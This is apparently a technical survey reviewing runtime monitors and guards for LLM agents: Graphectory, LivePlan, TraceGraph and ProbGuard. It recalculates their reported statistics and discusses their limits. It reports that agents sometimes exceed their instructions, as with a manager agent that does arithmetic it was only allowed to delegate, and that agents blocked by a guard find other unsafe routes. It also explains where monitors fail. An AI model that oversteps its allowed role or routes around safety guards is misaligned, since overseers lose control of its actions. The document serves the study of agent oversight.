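The paper gives the improvement in resolution rate as 6.9% to 23.5%, and as 11.9% on average. All three figures are percentage points. The range covers the three models, whose simple average would be 14.5 points. The 11.9 comes from pooling the cases, more than half of which belong to Devstral, the model with the smallest gain. Converted back into counts, the percentages imply 9 resolved cases out of 86 without the monitor and 19 out of 85 with it, or 10.5% and 22.4%. (Devstral's monitored percentages fit 45 runs, not 46.)

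The number of resolved cases more than doubled, but the increase was only ten. The three models had attempted 1,500 issues in total, so ten more successes would raise their combined score by about 0.7 percentage points. That is less than the typical variation between two sweeps of the same agent.

The comparison also favours the monitor. Without it, a case counted as resolved only if all of the two or three runs that showed the problem succeeded, whereas with it the agent apparently needed to succeed only once. An agent that solves an issue half the time would pass the stricter test a quarter of the time with two runs and an eighth of the time with three. The stricter rule could therefore account for a good part of the ten extra successes.

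Liu and colleagues also report that monitoring made 94.1% of the runs non-problematic. This matches the share of runs without oscillation (80 of 85), but 11 runs still violated the plan, so at most 87% were free of both problems. Oscillation also fell partly because the monitor deletes repeated steps from the record.

### Does the graph or the advice help?

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, gives a better test. It presents LivePlan, which uses an extended version of the same graph and string. When a rule detects a problem, LivePlan can get advice on the next step from a stronger model. It also checks each action before the scaffold runs it. That check would matter for an agent that sends messages, because deleting a step from the history doesn't recall a message already sent.

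The team compared LivePlan with two simpler versions on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to limit the effect of memorized solutions. The first uses the graph's rules but sends only fixed messages, much like the original monitor. The second does not use the graph and gets advice from the stronger model every five steps. The table shows the share of issues resolved among those on which two ordinary runs had the same outcome.

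| Model | No help | Rules and fixed messages | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.8% | 20.3% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9% | 12.7% | 18.3% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53.0% | 53.0% | 54.3% | 56.4% |

The fixed messages improved Gemini's result by 3.8 points but barely helped the other two models, so much of LivePlan's gain seems to come from the stronger model's advice. Using the graph to decide when to ask for advice added 0.5 to 3.2 points over asking every five steps, which is small enough for run-to-run variation to matter. The LivePlan paper recommends repeated paired runs for measuring such effects.

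LivePlan also raises the stagnation threshold from five steps in one phase to seven. In ordinary runs, the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps when the run succeeded and 7.61 when it failed, so the original limit would probably trigger in many healthy runs. Even with better thresholds, such rules miss reasoning errors that can be noticed only by reading the text, as *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, points out. Bouzenia and Pradel found that mismatches between an agent's thoughts and its actions were rare but strongly linked to failure. The original Graphectory's rules can't detect these mismatches because its graphs have no nodes for thoughts.

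### Are the phase labels right?

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) checked a version of the rules that separates reproducing the bug from the rest of localization. Two people labelled 320 actions without seeing the automatic labels. Agreement among the two people's labels and the automatic ones was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.99. But the sample contained only the first action of each phase in a run, such as the first test after the first patch. The check therefore provides little evidence about the harder cases later in a run, when an agent is moving between a failed patch and a new search.

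Even with correct labels, departing from the plan isn't always a mistake. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy issues, where the description contained enough to find the bug. Across the four models in *From Plan to Action*, 31 issues were consistently solvable only when the researchers removed the plan from the instructions. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep patching the code to satisfy it. Some of the successes without a plan may have come from memorized fixes. Overall, removing the plan lowered every model's score, so the plan is a reasonable default, though it doesn't reliably define correct behaviour.

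### The same signal in other scaffolds

The monitor treats repetition and missing tests as bad signs. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such assumptions on 64,380 SWE-bench runs from 126 configurations. Each configuration paired a model with one of 43 scaffolds. For each signal, they counted how many configurations had less of it in successful runs than in failed ones, and how many had more.

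| Signal | Less in successful runs | More in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 111 | 4 |
| Backtracking between kinds of action | 102 | 8 |
| Commands repeated exactly | 86 | 15 |
| Errors | 47 | 48 |
| A test after an edit | 33 | 50 |

These results support the rule against oscillation much more strongly than the rule against skipping validation. Length, backtracking and similar measures were associated with the outcome in the same direction in almost every configuration, though they overlap so much that *Same Signal, Different Semantics* treats them as one finding about complexity. Testing after an edit was associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33.

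The paper's explanation is that errors mean different things in different workflows. In a scaffold built around quick rounds of editing and testing, they can mean that the agent is persisting with repairs, while in one that encourages long exploration, they can mean that it is stuck.

The even split for errors is weak evidence on its own, because a signal with no effect in any configuration would also split about 50–50 by chance. I², the share of the variation between configurations that exceeds sampling noise, is a better guide. It was 69% for errors and 75% for testing after an edit, so the effects do differ between configurations, but the counts don't show how many are truly positive and how many are truly negative. The data are also observational, and harder issues may produce both longer runs and more failures.

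Even a rule that works in the same direction in every scaffold needs a different threshold in each. The scaffold explained 64% of the variation in how strongly length predicted failure, while the model family explained 10%. The scaffold's true share is lower than 64%, because with so many scaffolds even randomly shuffled labels explained about 33% on average. The result was still well above chance. A limit of five or seven steps chosen on SWE-agent should be checked against another scaffold's own successful runs before it is used there.

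### Beyond software repair

Using Graphectory in another field requires new phases and new rules for assigning them. For the meeting agent, the phases could be finding information (F), changing the calendar (C) and notifying people (N). Each tool does one kind of job, so its name would be enough to assign the phase. Run A becomes F₂CN and run B becomes F₃CFCN.

Run C, in which update_event fails and the agent tells Ana the wrong time, also becomes F₂CN. A monitor that checked only the string would approve run C and might send run B a warning for checking the calendar twice. But the graph of run C records the failed update, so a monitor could catch the mistake with a rule that blocks send_message until an update has succeeded. Someone who knows how meetings work would have to write that rule.

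## TraceGraph: comparing many models' runs on one shared graph

Liu and colleagues give each run its own graph. To compare many runs, an analyst can instead merge them into one graph. The field of process mining has long done this with records of business processes. Its method is simpler than TraceGraph and a good place to start.

### Event logs and directly-follows graphs

Process mining begins with an event log, a table in which each row is one event. Every row needs a case (one execution of the process), an activity and a timestamp, as van der Aalst explains in *A practitioner's guide to process mining* (2019). In a purchasing department, a case might be an order. For an agent, the case can be a run, and the activity can be the name of the tool.

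A directly-follows graph has a node for each activity and an arrow from one activity to another if the second ever came immediately after the first. The number on the arrow counts how often this happened. Runs A and B of the meeting task produce these arrows:

| From | To | Count |
|---|---|---|
| start | find_event | 1 |
| start | find_contact | 1 |
| find_contact | find_event | 1 |
| find_event | get_free_slots | 2 |
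| get_free_slots | update_event | 3 |
| update_event | get_free_slots | 1 |
| update_event | send_message | 2 |
| send_message | end | 2 |

The loop between get_free_slots and update_event comes from run B's retry. A loop can also appear when no run repeated a call. If a third run called find_event and then find_contact, the graph would have arrows in both directions between them, as if the agent had gone back and forth.

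Van der Aalst simulated 10,000 cases of a process with seven activities, some of which could happen in any order. The cases followed 1,159 different sequences. The resulting graph was almost fully connected, with loops among activities that never happened more than once in a case. Commercial tools let users hide the rarer arrows, but the simplified graph can also mislead. In the simulation, a confirmation eventually followed every request, but the arrow between them showed only the 2,530 cases in which the confirmation came immediately after the request.

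An arrow also doesn't prove that the second step needed the first, as *TraceCompiler* (2026) points out. In run B, find_event comes right after find_contact but could have worked without it.

The graph depends heavily on what counts as an activity. Tool names work for the meeting agent, but the graph of a coding agent that does everything through a shell would have a single node with an arrow to itself. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) addresses a similar problem for chat agents, whose events are free text. A language model reads all the sessions, writes a shared list of activities, such as requesting confirmation, and labels each turn with an activity from the list.

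### Intended and unintended variation

A developer looking at a merged graph will want to know which branches are intended. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, studied this with a toy calculator made of three agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. One agent split up expressions, one did arithmetic with tools, and a manager delegated work to both. The researchers ran the calculator 290 times on the same input, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, and logged every tool call and the agent that made it.

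They call a branching point a decision point if the developer's instructions account for it, and a variation point if it arises only from the model's inconsistency. To tell the two apart, they give a language model a description of the split and ask it to find a matching statement in the instructions.

The merged graphs showed two kinds of unplanned behaviour. The calculating agent sometimes called the tool for evaluating parentheses because the model had added parentheses to an input that had none. In most runs, the manager did arithmetic, although its instructions allowed it only to delegate. Giving the manager an explicitly empty list of tools didn't completely stop this, but stricter instructions did.

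The automatic check was less successful. After a division, either the calculating agent or the manager made the next addition. The language model found an instruction about the order of operations and classified the split as a decision point. But Fournier and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction only explained why addition came next, not which agent should do it, which was the part that varied.

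Finding rare branches takes many runs. If a share p of runs takes a branch, the chance of missing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% branch at least once. For one sum on a toy calculator, only 122 of the 290 runs reached the split after division, so the researchers would have needed about 420 more runs to have the same chance of seeing a 1% branch there.

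The same IBM group later used differences between runs to repair an agent's instructions. In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) look for features of each step's output that separate successful runs from failed ones, and have a language model write corrections based on those features. The corrections raised a ReAct agent's accuracy on GAIA by 5.2 percentage points, or about 11 more successes in 210 runs, but the test used only 42 tasks.

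### How TraceGraph builds its map

Merging the runs of different models is harder, because models use different commands for the same purpose and researchers often have only a few runs per model. In *TraceGraph*, Nian, Chen and colleagues (2026) pool all the models' runs of a task and build one graph from them. They look at which model produced each run only after the graph is fixed.

They first turn each step into a set of keys. The keys record the tool, the general type of action, the class of shell command, any file mentioned, a pattern in the result (such as an error or a passed test), and whether the step came in the first, middle or last third of the run. Web-search steps have a few extra keys, such as the domain of the page. The similarity of two steps i and j is a weighted Jaccard score:

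sim(i, j) = total weight of the keys both steps have / total weight of the keys either step has

Rarer keys weigh more. Suppose three steps have the keys below, with weights chosen for illustration.

| Key | Weight | Step X | Step Y | Step Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: edit | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Middle third of the run | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Result: error | 1 | yes | | yes |
| Result: success | 1 | | yes | |
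| File: client.py | 3 | yes | yes | |
| File: models.py | 3 | | | yes |

X shares three keys with Y and three with Z, so both pairs would score 3/5 without weights. With the weights, X and Y score 4/6, or 0.67, and X and Z score 2/8, or 0.25, because editing the same file counts for much more than getting an error.

The keys leave out most arguments, so steps with very different effects can have identical keys. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, warns that, across the field, records with a uniform structure don't necessarily have the same meaning.

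In the graph, each step from each run is a node. An edge connects two steps only if each is among the other's six most similar steps. The edge's weight is exp(−d/0.35), where d = 1 − sim. This weight would be 0.39 for X and Y and 0.12 for X and Z. The edges therefore represent similarity, unlike the arrows of a directly-follows graph, which represent order.

Nian and colleagues then divide the graph into blocks. A block (a biconnected component) is a group of steps that stays connected if any one of them is removed. A gate is a step whose removal would disconnect the graph. If two triangles share one corner, each triangle is a block and the shared corner is a gate. They represent each run as the sequence of blocks it visits. Of the 427 tasks, 408 produced usable graphs, with an average of 16.1 blocks each.

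Outcomes come in only at this point. Each block gets the value

s = (successful runs that visited it + ½) / (all runs that visited it + 1) − the task's average success rate

If half of all runs succeed, a block with three successes among four visiting runs has a value of 3.5/5 − 0.5 = 0.2, and a block with none among four has 0.5/5 − 0.5 = −0.4. Adding ½ to the number of successes and 1 to the number of visiting runs keeps a block visited by only one or two runs from getting an extreme value. The values then spread between neighbouring blocks over 24 rounds. The top quarter of the blocks with positive values become productive cores, and the bottom quarter of those with negative values become traps. These labels are relative, so even a task on which most runs succeed can have traps.

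Three events summarize each run:

- Access: the run visits at least one core.
- Trap exposure: the run visits at least one trap.
- Repair: the run visits a trap and later reaches a core.

A run that goes from a trap to a core has Access, Trap exposure and Repair. A run that goes from a core to a trap and ends there has Access and Trap exposure but no Repair. On the SWE-bench task django-9296, a run by DeepSeek-R1 entered a trap and got back to a core, a run by Gemini 2.5 Flash went straight to a core, and a run by Qwen3-Next cycled between two blocks and never got out.

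### Do the blocks and traps mean anything?

Two annotators from the team checked samples of the graphs without seeing which model made each run or whether it succeeded. Excluding pairs they were unsure about, they judged 84.8% of step pairs from the same block to be similar, compared with 40.2% of pairs from different blocks. The gap was 89 percentage points on SWE-bench but only 25 on TerminalBench, so the blocks are much easier to interpret on some benchmarks than on others.

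The annotators saw a change of strategy or phase at 82 of 100 places where a run crossed a gate, 4.6 times the rate for randomly chosen consecutive steps.

The cores and traps did worst. The annotators saw productive progress in 34% of 50 core blocks and 16% of 50 trap blocks. The reported p-value of 0.032 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The annotators classified another 36% of the trap blocks as exploration. In one of these, agents working on a Django issue opened scattered parts of a file without settling on a fix, and most of the runs that visited the block failed. Reading unfamiliar code isn't a mistake in itself, so "trap" is a misleading name for such a block. The label means only that runs passing through the block or its neighbours tended to end badly.

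### Avoiding traps or recovering from them

The data are 7,329 runs by DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Next, with up to about four runs per model on each task. The table shows how much more often each event occurred in successful runs than in failed ones, in percentage points. MCPBench gives scores instead of a pass or fail, so its runs are weighted by score. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

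| Benchmark | Runs | Access | Trap exposure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 747 | +76.9 | +6.5* | +11.1 |
| Search (web research) | 3,270 | +46.8 | +1.4* | +2.9 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 984 | +51.9 | −40.1 | +3.2* |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 1,429 | +68.9 | −12.4 | +0.6* |
| MCPBench (combining tools) | 899 | +21.6 | −16.6 | +2.0* |

On τ²-bench, successful runs mostly stayed out of traps. Nian and colleagues suggest this is because a wrong change to a customer's records can be hard to undo. On SWE-bench, successful runs entered traps about as often as failed ones but recovered more often, which makes sense because a coding agent can revert a bad edit. If this reading is right, developers of customer-service agents should concentrate on preventing mistakes, while developers of coding agents should concentrate on helping the agents recover from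 them.

However, outcomes define the regions, so the regions can't independently explain the outcomes. A core is a block where successful runs gather, so successful runs will almost inevitably show more Access. This would happen even if the blocks were meaningless, because with about 20 runs per task, some blocks would have more successes than others by luck, and the method would label the best of them cores. Repair has a similar problem. Only a run that reaches a core can count as a Repair, so a 77-point gap in Access raises successful runs' Repair even if they are no better at escaping traps.

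The Trap exposure column is more informative. The definition pushes every benchmark towards a negative number, but the values for SWE-bench and Search aren't negative. The figures still pool easy and hard tasks, so they may partly reflect which tasks had traps that were easy to enter. Nian and colleagues say that the regions describe past runs and don't predict new ones.

The result of a whole run is also a crude label for one part of it. *RewardFlow* (2026) notes that successful and failed runs can pass through the same state and separate later. To train agents, it merges runs into a graph whose edges are the moves that agents made, so it can count the moves between a state and an observed success.

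A fairer test would build the map from some runs and score others. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues do this in *AgentLens* by merging a coding task's passing runs into a tree of known solutions, always leaving out the run they are scoring. The difference in scores between passing and failing runs was still statistically significant, although with 1,815 runs even a small difference would be. The researchers classified 10.7% of the passing runs as "lucky", for example because the agent had retried blindly or never checked its fix.

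AgentLens needs at least five passing runs of a task, and 13 of its 60 tasks didn't have enough. TraceGraph is less limited because it can also use failed runs, but it still needs some runs to build a graph for a task, and some successful ones to show where a productive core might be.

### Stepping in at a trap

Nian and colleagues also tested whether they could use past traps to decide when to help an agent during a run. New tasks have no graph, so they stored the keys of steps in known traps and compared each new step with them. The detector ignores which third of the run a step belongs to, because that can't be known until the run ends. It fires if the step is similar enough to a stored trap step, is less similar to steps from better regions, and is an edit or a submission that involves a file.

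The experiment covered all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and three newer models. When the detector fired, the researchers saved the files and the conversation, then continued from that point in three ways. The first changed nothing, leaving the temperature at 0.6. The second raised the temperature to 0.9. The third kept the temperature at 0.6 and added a note with instructions to reread the error, find the smallest relevant piece of code and make one minimal change. Each version could take 30 steps in total. The table shows the share of these cases that each version resolved.

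| Model | Cases | No change | Higher temperature | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 214 | 29.4% | 30.8% | 34.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 196 | 48.0% | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 206 | 44.7% | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| All cases | 616 | 40.4% | 43.5% | 42.9% |
| Issues where the detector fired for all three | 288 | 41.0% | 44.8% | 43.8% |

The higher temperature gained 3.1 percentage points across all 616 cases, or 19 more resolved issues. It gained 3.8 points, or 11 more, on the 96 issues where the detector fired for all three models. Those cases are among the 616, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first. The p-values of 0.016 and 0.045 are one-sided, and a two-sided test would roughly double them, putting the second above the usual 5% threshold. The 19 successes would add about 1.3 points to the average score over all 1,500 attempts (three models on 500 issues).

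The note helped Qwen most, while the higher temperature helped the other two. On one Django issue, the note made GLM-5.1 do worse. GLM focused on the example it was examining, fixed that case, and broke three tests that had passed before. Without the note, it resolved the issue at either temperature.

The bigger problem is that the most successful change, a higher temperature, used the graph only to decide when to intervene. All three versions started where the detector had fired, and none started at a randomly chosen edit, so the gain might come from more varied sampling at any point in a run. LivePlan ran a similar control, comparing advice triggered by its graph with advice every five steps. It's also unclear why a trap should be a good moment to intervene on SWE-bench, where successful runs entered traps at least as often as failed ones.

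### Habits that models keep across tasks

TraceGraph compares models on one task at a time. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (September 2026), Zhao, Gao and colleagues look for habits that a model keeps across tasks and scaffolds. They collected 345,667 traces from 21 benchmarks, covering 80 models and 50 scaffolds.

A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the behaviour in each step, such as planning, executing or evaluating, and a word-counting program measured the text's style. This gave 318 features, such as how often planning follows evaluation. Zhao and colleagues kept the 79 that were stable within a task, consistent across kinds of task and different between models. They used factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together, to reduce these to six traits: planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

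A planful model states its next move at almost every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful, and GPT-5.1 was the least. Planfulness was the only trait with a significant positive correlation with success (r = 0.38), and Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly helps. But newer models were also more planful (r = 0.42), and they are usually more capable for other reasons. The success rates also weren't adjusted for difficulty, so a model run on easier benchmarks would look more successful.

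The six traits were only weakly related to how models described themselves on a standard personality questionnaire, with correlations averaging 0.11 in strength.

The behaviour labels are a weak point because GPT-OSS-120B, which assigned them, agreed poorly with a person who labelled 56 of the same steps. Kappa was 0.30 overall and 0.22 for planning. GPT-OSS-120B labelled 22 of the steps as planning, while the person labelled 11. Planfulness is calculated from these labels, so it may partly measure which phrases lead GPT-OSS-120B to label a step as planning.

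The final analysis used 27,803 traces, about 8% of the collection. Zhao and colleagues excluded most of the rest for ordinary reasons, such as a limit of 30 traces for each combination of model, task and scaffold. But they also had to discard 1,452 runs that branched into a tree and 2,162 with several agents, because features such as "what follows planning" require a single sequence of steps. Directly-follows counts and TraceGraph's Repair also require a single sequence. When several agents work at the same time, the next line in the log may come from a different agent doing unrelated work.

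## ProbGuard: predicting the rest of a run with a Markov chain learned from traces

TraceGraph's detector and Graphectory's monitor step in when an agent's recent steps look bad. ProbGuard tries to step in earlier by estimating how likely the rest of the run is to reach a state that a developer has declared unsafe. Wang and Sun (2025) presented the system under its original name, *Pro2Guard*.

The main example in the ProbGuard paper is a household robot controlled by a language model. Putting a metal fork in a microwave is harmless while the microwave is off, as is running the microwave without the fork, but running it with the fork inside is dangerous. A rule that triggers only on a dangerous action therefore catches only the last step.

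### From observations to a few states

ProbGuard first reduces each observation to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates. Experts can write them, or developers can take them from safety guidelines. The fork example needs two predicates, whether the fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. An abstract state is the list of answers, so k predicates give at most 2ᵏ states. A run of any length can then be described with the same four states, plus one for "finished", which leaves out everything else about the kitchen.

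The model over these states is a discrete-time Markov chain. It has a finite set of states and a table of probabilities P(s′ | s), each the chance that the next state is s′ if the current one is s. That chance depends only on the current state, not on how the run reached it.

ProbGuard estimates the probabilities from recorded traces. If Cᵢⱼ is the number of times state j followed state i, then for every valid transition

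Pᵢⱼ = (Cᵢⱼ + α) / Σₖ (Cᵢₖ + α)

where the sum covers the valid transitions out of i. The developer decides which transitions are valid, and the rest get a probability of zero. The small constant α, called Laplace smoothing, keeps a possible but unobserved transition from looking impossible.

This small version of the fork example uses invented counts from 80 runs. It leaves out steps that change neither answer, treats changing both answers at once as invalid, and sets α to 1. Each cell gives the count, then the smoothed probability.

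| Current state | Fork out, off | Fork out, on | Fork in, off | Fork in, on (unsafe) | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork out, off (start) | | 17 (0.18) | 7 (0.08) | invalid | 73 (0.74) |
| Fork out, on | 13 (0.70) | | invalid | 0 (0.05) | 4 (0.25) |
| Fork in, off | 4 (0.50) | invalid | | 2 (0.30) | 1 (0.20) |

Let h₀, h₁ and h₂ be the chances of ever reaching the unsafe state from the three rows, in order. Each is the average of the chances one step later:

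h₀ = 0.18h₁ + 0.08h₂

h₁ = 0.70h₀ + 0.05

h₂ = 0.50h₀ + 0.30

The solution is h₀ = 0.040, h₁ = 0.078 and h₂ = 0.320, so the chance of staying safe falls from 96% at the start to 68% once the fork is inside. In Wang and Sun's own chain, the risk is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 with the fork inside.

Smoothing changes the estimates a lot with so few runs. Two of the 80 runs (2.5%) were unsafe, and smoothing raised the estimated risk of an unsafe run to 4.0%. When the microwave was running without the fork inside, smoothing raised the estimated risk from 1.9% to 7.8%, although no run had put a fork into a running microwave. With a limit of 5%, the robot would trigger an alarm whenever it heated soup.

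### The check at run time

The developer writes the limit as a formula such as P≤0.05 [F unsafe], where F means "eventually". At each step, ProbGuard evaluates the predicates on the latest observation, finds the matching state and compares its risk with the limit. If the risk exceeds the limit, ProbGuard can ask the user to approve, ask the model to reconsider and explain why the state is risky, or carry out a fixed action such as stopping. In the fork example, it intervenes as soon as the fork is inside, two steps before the unsafe state.

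Solving the chain again for each decision took about 430 milliseconds. The chain doesn't change during a run, so ProbGuard can calculate every state's risk beforehand. Looking up the risk instead cut the delay to between 5 and 29 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a language model's response time.

### Household tasks

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on a ReAct agent in simulated homes, choosing tasks that could become dangerous. They compared it with AgentSpec, an earlier system that enforces hand-written rules and comes from an overlapping team. In "stop" mode ProbGuard ends the run, and in "reflect" mode it prompts the model to reconsider. A run can be both unsafe and complete, so the last column gives the possible range for runs that were both safe and complete, calculated from the other two columns.

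| Guard | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Safe and complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 19–59% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% | 40–59% |
| ProbGuard, stop at 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 8–10% |
| ProbGuard, stop at 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 20–41% |
| ProbGuard, stop at 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 20–49% |
| ProbGuard, reflect at 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 34–48% |

The strictest setting almost eliminated unsafe runs, mainly because the agent rarely got to finish a task. Even in the best case, it left fewer safe and complete runs than no guard. At 0.5 and 0.7, ProbGuard did worse than AgentSpec on both safety and completion. Reflect mode is the most promising. Its rate of unsafe runs was 5.7 percentage points lower than AgentSpec's, but its completion rate was also 11.6 points lower.

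According to the paper's summary, reflect mode enforced safety on 65.37% of unsafe tasks while maintaining 80.4% task completion. These figures make it sound better than it was because both are relative to runs with no guard. The share of unsafe runs fell by 65.37%, from 40.6% to 14.1%, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without the guard, or 47.7% of all runs.

Some of the lost completions were of tasks an agent should not complete, such as heating a fork in a microwave. This is why Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, recommend reporting the share of tasks completed both correctly and safely. They describe a study on τ-bench in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. They caution that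 this finding comes from a single study.

### Driving

The second experiment used Apollo, an open-source self-driving platform, in seven simulated scenarios that could lead to a collision or a traffic violation. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation at limits of 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.7, it did so in only one scenario.

| Limit | Scenarios with a warning | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 of 7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds |
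| 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds |
| 0.7 | 1 of 7 | 0.35 seconds |

The long warning times at 0.3 are of limited use because that limit can also trigger warnings in safer states. For one collision scenario, Wang and Sun list the estimated risk in three states before a collision or arrival. It was 47% when the car was almost stationary with no priority vehicle or pedestrian ahead, 42% when it was moving with none ahead, and 57% when it was moving towards a vehicle with right of way. A limit of 0.3 triggers a warning in all three states. A limit of 0.5 triggers one only in the third, but in that scenario it gave only 1.76 seconds' notice, compared with 23.87 at 0.3.

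### Same state, different history

A ReAct agent chooses its next action from its whole history, including the user's request, but the chain gives every run in the same state the same risk. Suppose half of the robots that have put a fork in the microwave were told to heat it, and have a 60% chance of turning the microwave on. The other half are tidying up, and have a 4% chance. The chain would give all of them a risk of 32%. ProbGuard would miss the first group if its limit were 50%, and would needlessly interrupt the second if its limit were 10%.

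Wang and Sun avoid this particular mixture by learning a separate chain for each task or environment. But a new request has no chain until somebody collects traces for it, so the method can't be used for many of the open-ended tasks people use agents for.

Two runs of the same task can also be in the same state but continue differently. For the meeting agent, the predicates could be whether the meeting has moved and whether Ana has a message, with "message but no move" as the unsafe state. Both predicates are false before the first update and after a failed one, but run C went wrong only after its update had failed. A third predicate, "the last update failed", would distinguish the two situations. The driving experiment uses a similar predicate, which records whether the car broke a given law in the last 100 time frames. But each extra predicate can double the number of states, which leaves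 fewer observations for each state.

Experts don't have to choose the predicates. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to abstract an agent's actions and observations before it learns a Markov chain. It also cites work by Koohestani and colleagues that derives predicates with decision trees. Automatic selection saves work but doesn't guarantee that the chosen states contain all the relevant history.

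*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's earlier steps help predict its next one. It grouped steps into broad types, such as "search" and "edit", and calculated the uncertainty about the next type in bits. In runs by the coding agent SWE-agent, this uncertainty was 2.16 bits with no context, 1.06 given the last step, 0.80 given the last two and 0.79 given the last three. The last step therefore provides most of the useful information, but adding the one before it removes about a quarter of the remaining uncertainty. These averages are only mildly reassuring for a safety monitor, because a rare dangerous action hardly affects them.

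A developer can also test the assumption on the traces themselves. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) compares a first-order chain, which uses only the current state, with a second-order chain, which also uses the previous one:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of each chain, which measures how well it fits, and k is the number of adjustable probabilities in it. If ΔAIC is negative, the extra history improves the fit by more than the penalty for complexity, and the developer should reject the first-order chain. A second test checks whether the chain predicts how long successful runs take.

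On 15 sets of artificial traces in which the next state did depend on the previous state as well as the current one, the timing test rejected none of the first-order chains and the ΔAIC test rejected all of them. A chain can thus predict the length of runs well and still be wrong about which states follow which. The paper didn't apply the tests to real agent traces. With few traces, passing the ΔAIC test would be weak evidence that a first-order chain is adequate, because the penalty for a second-order chain is large and there is little data to outweigh it.

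### ProbGuard without expert predicates

Cho and colleagues also ran their own implementation of ProbGuard on coding and customer-service traces, which had no expert predicates. They used the type of the last activity as the state and tried to predict which runs would fail at their task. The table compares ProbGuard's best result over 20 settings with Cho and colleagues' method.

| Traces | ProbGuard, AUROC | Cho and colleagues' method, AUROC |
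|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | 0.709 | 0.941 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 0.723 | 0.864 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 0.566 | 0.779 |
| SWE-agent | 0.683 | 0.799 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 0.525 | 0.703 |

This comparison removes ProbGuard's predicates and replaces a specific unsafe state with general failure, so it doesn't test ProbGuard as designed. Cho and colleagues attribute the gap partly to ProbGuard having too few observations per state. But their own model also has one state per type of activity, so that can't be the main reason. A likelier reason is that their classifier also uses details such as message lengths and error rates in each state. The result suggests that transitions between types of action contain only some of the warning signs, and that ProbGuard depends heavily on good predicates.

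### What the guarantee covers

Wang and Sun give a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated risk is within ε of the true one, provided that the traces contain enough transitions out of every state. For a chain with m states, the paper's condition for each state amounts to

n ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2m/δ) × [¼ − (|½ − p| − ⅔ε)²]

where n is the number of observed transitions out of the state and p is whichever of its transition probabilities is closest to one half. In the paper's example, with ten states, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and p = 0.2, each such state needs about 1,087 observations.

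Dangerous states are usually rare, so this can take a huge number of runs. In the invented fork example, the developer would need about 1,370 observations of the state with the fork inside. That state occurred seven times in 80 runs, so collecting that many would take nearly 16,000 runs. Even then, an error of 0.05 would exceed the estimated risk of 0.04 at the start.

The proof in the newer version of the paper requires still more data when small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can add up to a large error in the final risk. If the chain amplifies errors twice as much, the proof requires at least about four times as many observations.

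The guarantee also assumes that the abstract states form a Markov chain. Wang and Sun call their independence assumption idealized but practical, because every run starts with a fresh task and environment. A fresh start makes one run independent of another, but it doesn't remove the influence of earlier steps within a run. More traces wouldn't remove it either. In the example with two groups of robots, they would only make the misleading average of 32% more precise. The guarantee also doesn't cover hazards that the predicates omit, so if they include only forks, a metal knife in the microwave counts as safe.

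### When the agent changes

The guarantee applies only to the agent that produced the traces. Suppose that when the fork is inside, a new model turns the microwave on 60% of the time instead of 30%, and the other two outcomes fall to 20% each. The true risk at the start rises from 4.0% to 6.6%, above the 5% limit, but ProbGuard keeps using the old figure until someone collects new traces.

Cho and colleagues provide some evidence on the effect of changing models, using τ²-bench runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old. An automaton built from one model's runs allowed, on average, 96–99% of the steps in another's. Predictions of failure transferred less well, with average AUROC falling from 0.926 to 0.773 on airline tasks, from 0.749 to 0.681 on retail and from 0.956 to 0.905 on telecom. The worst pair of models scored 0.54, close to chance. The models mostly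 made the same kinds of transition, but the signs of failure differed. ProbGuard's estimates depend on how often each transition happens, so a developer can't assume that they will stay accurate after a change of model.

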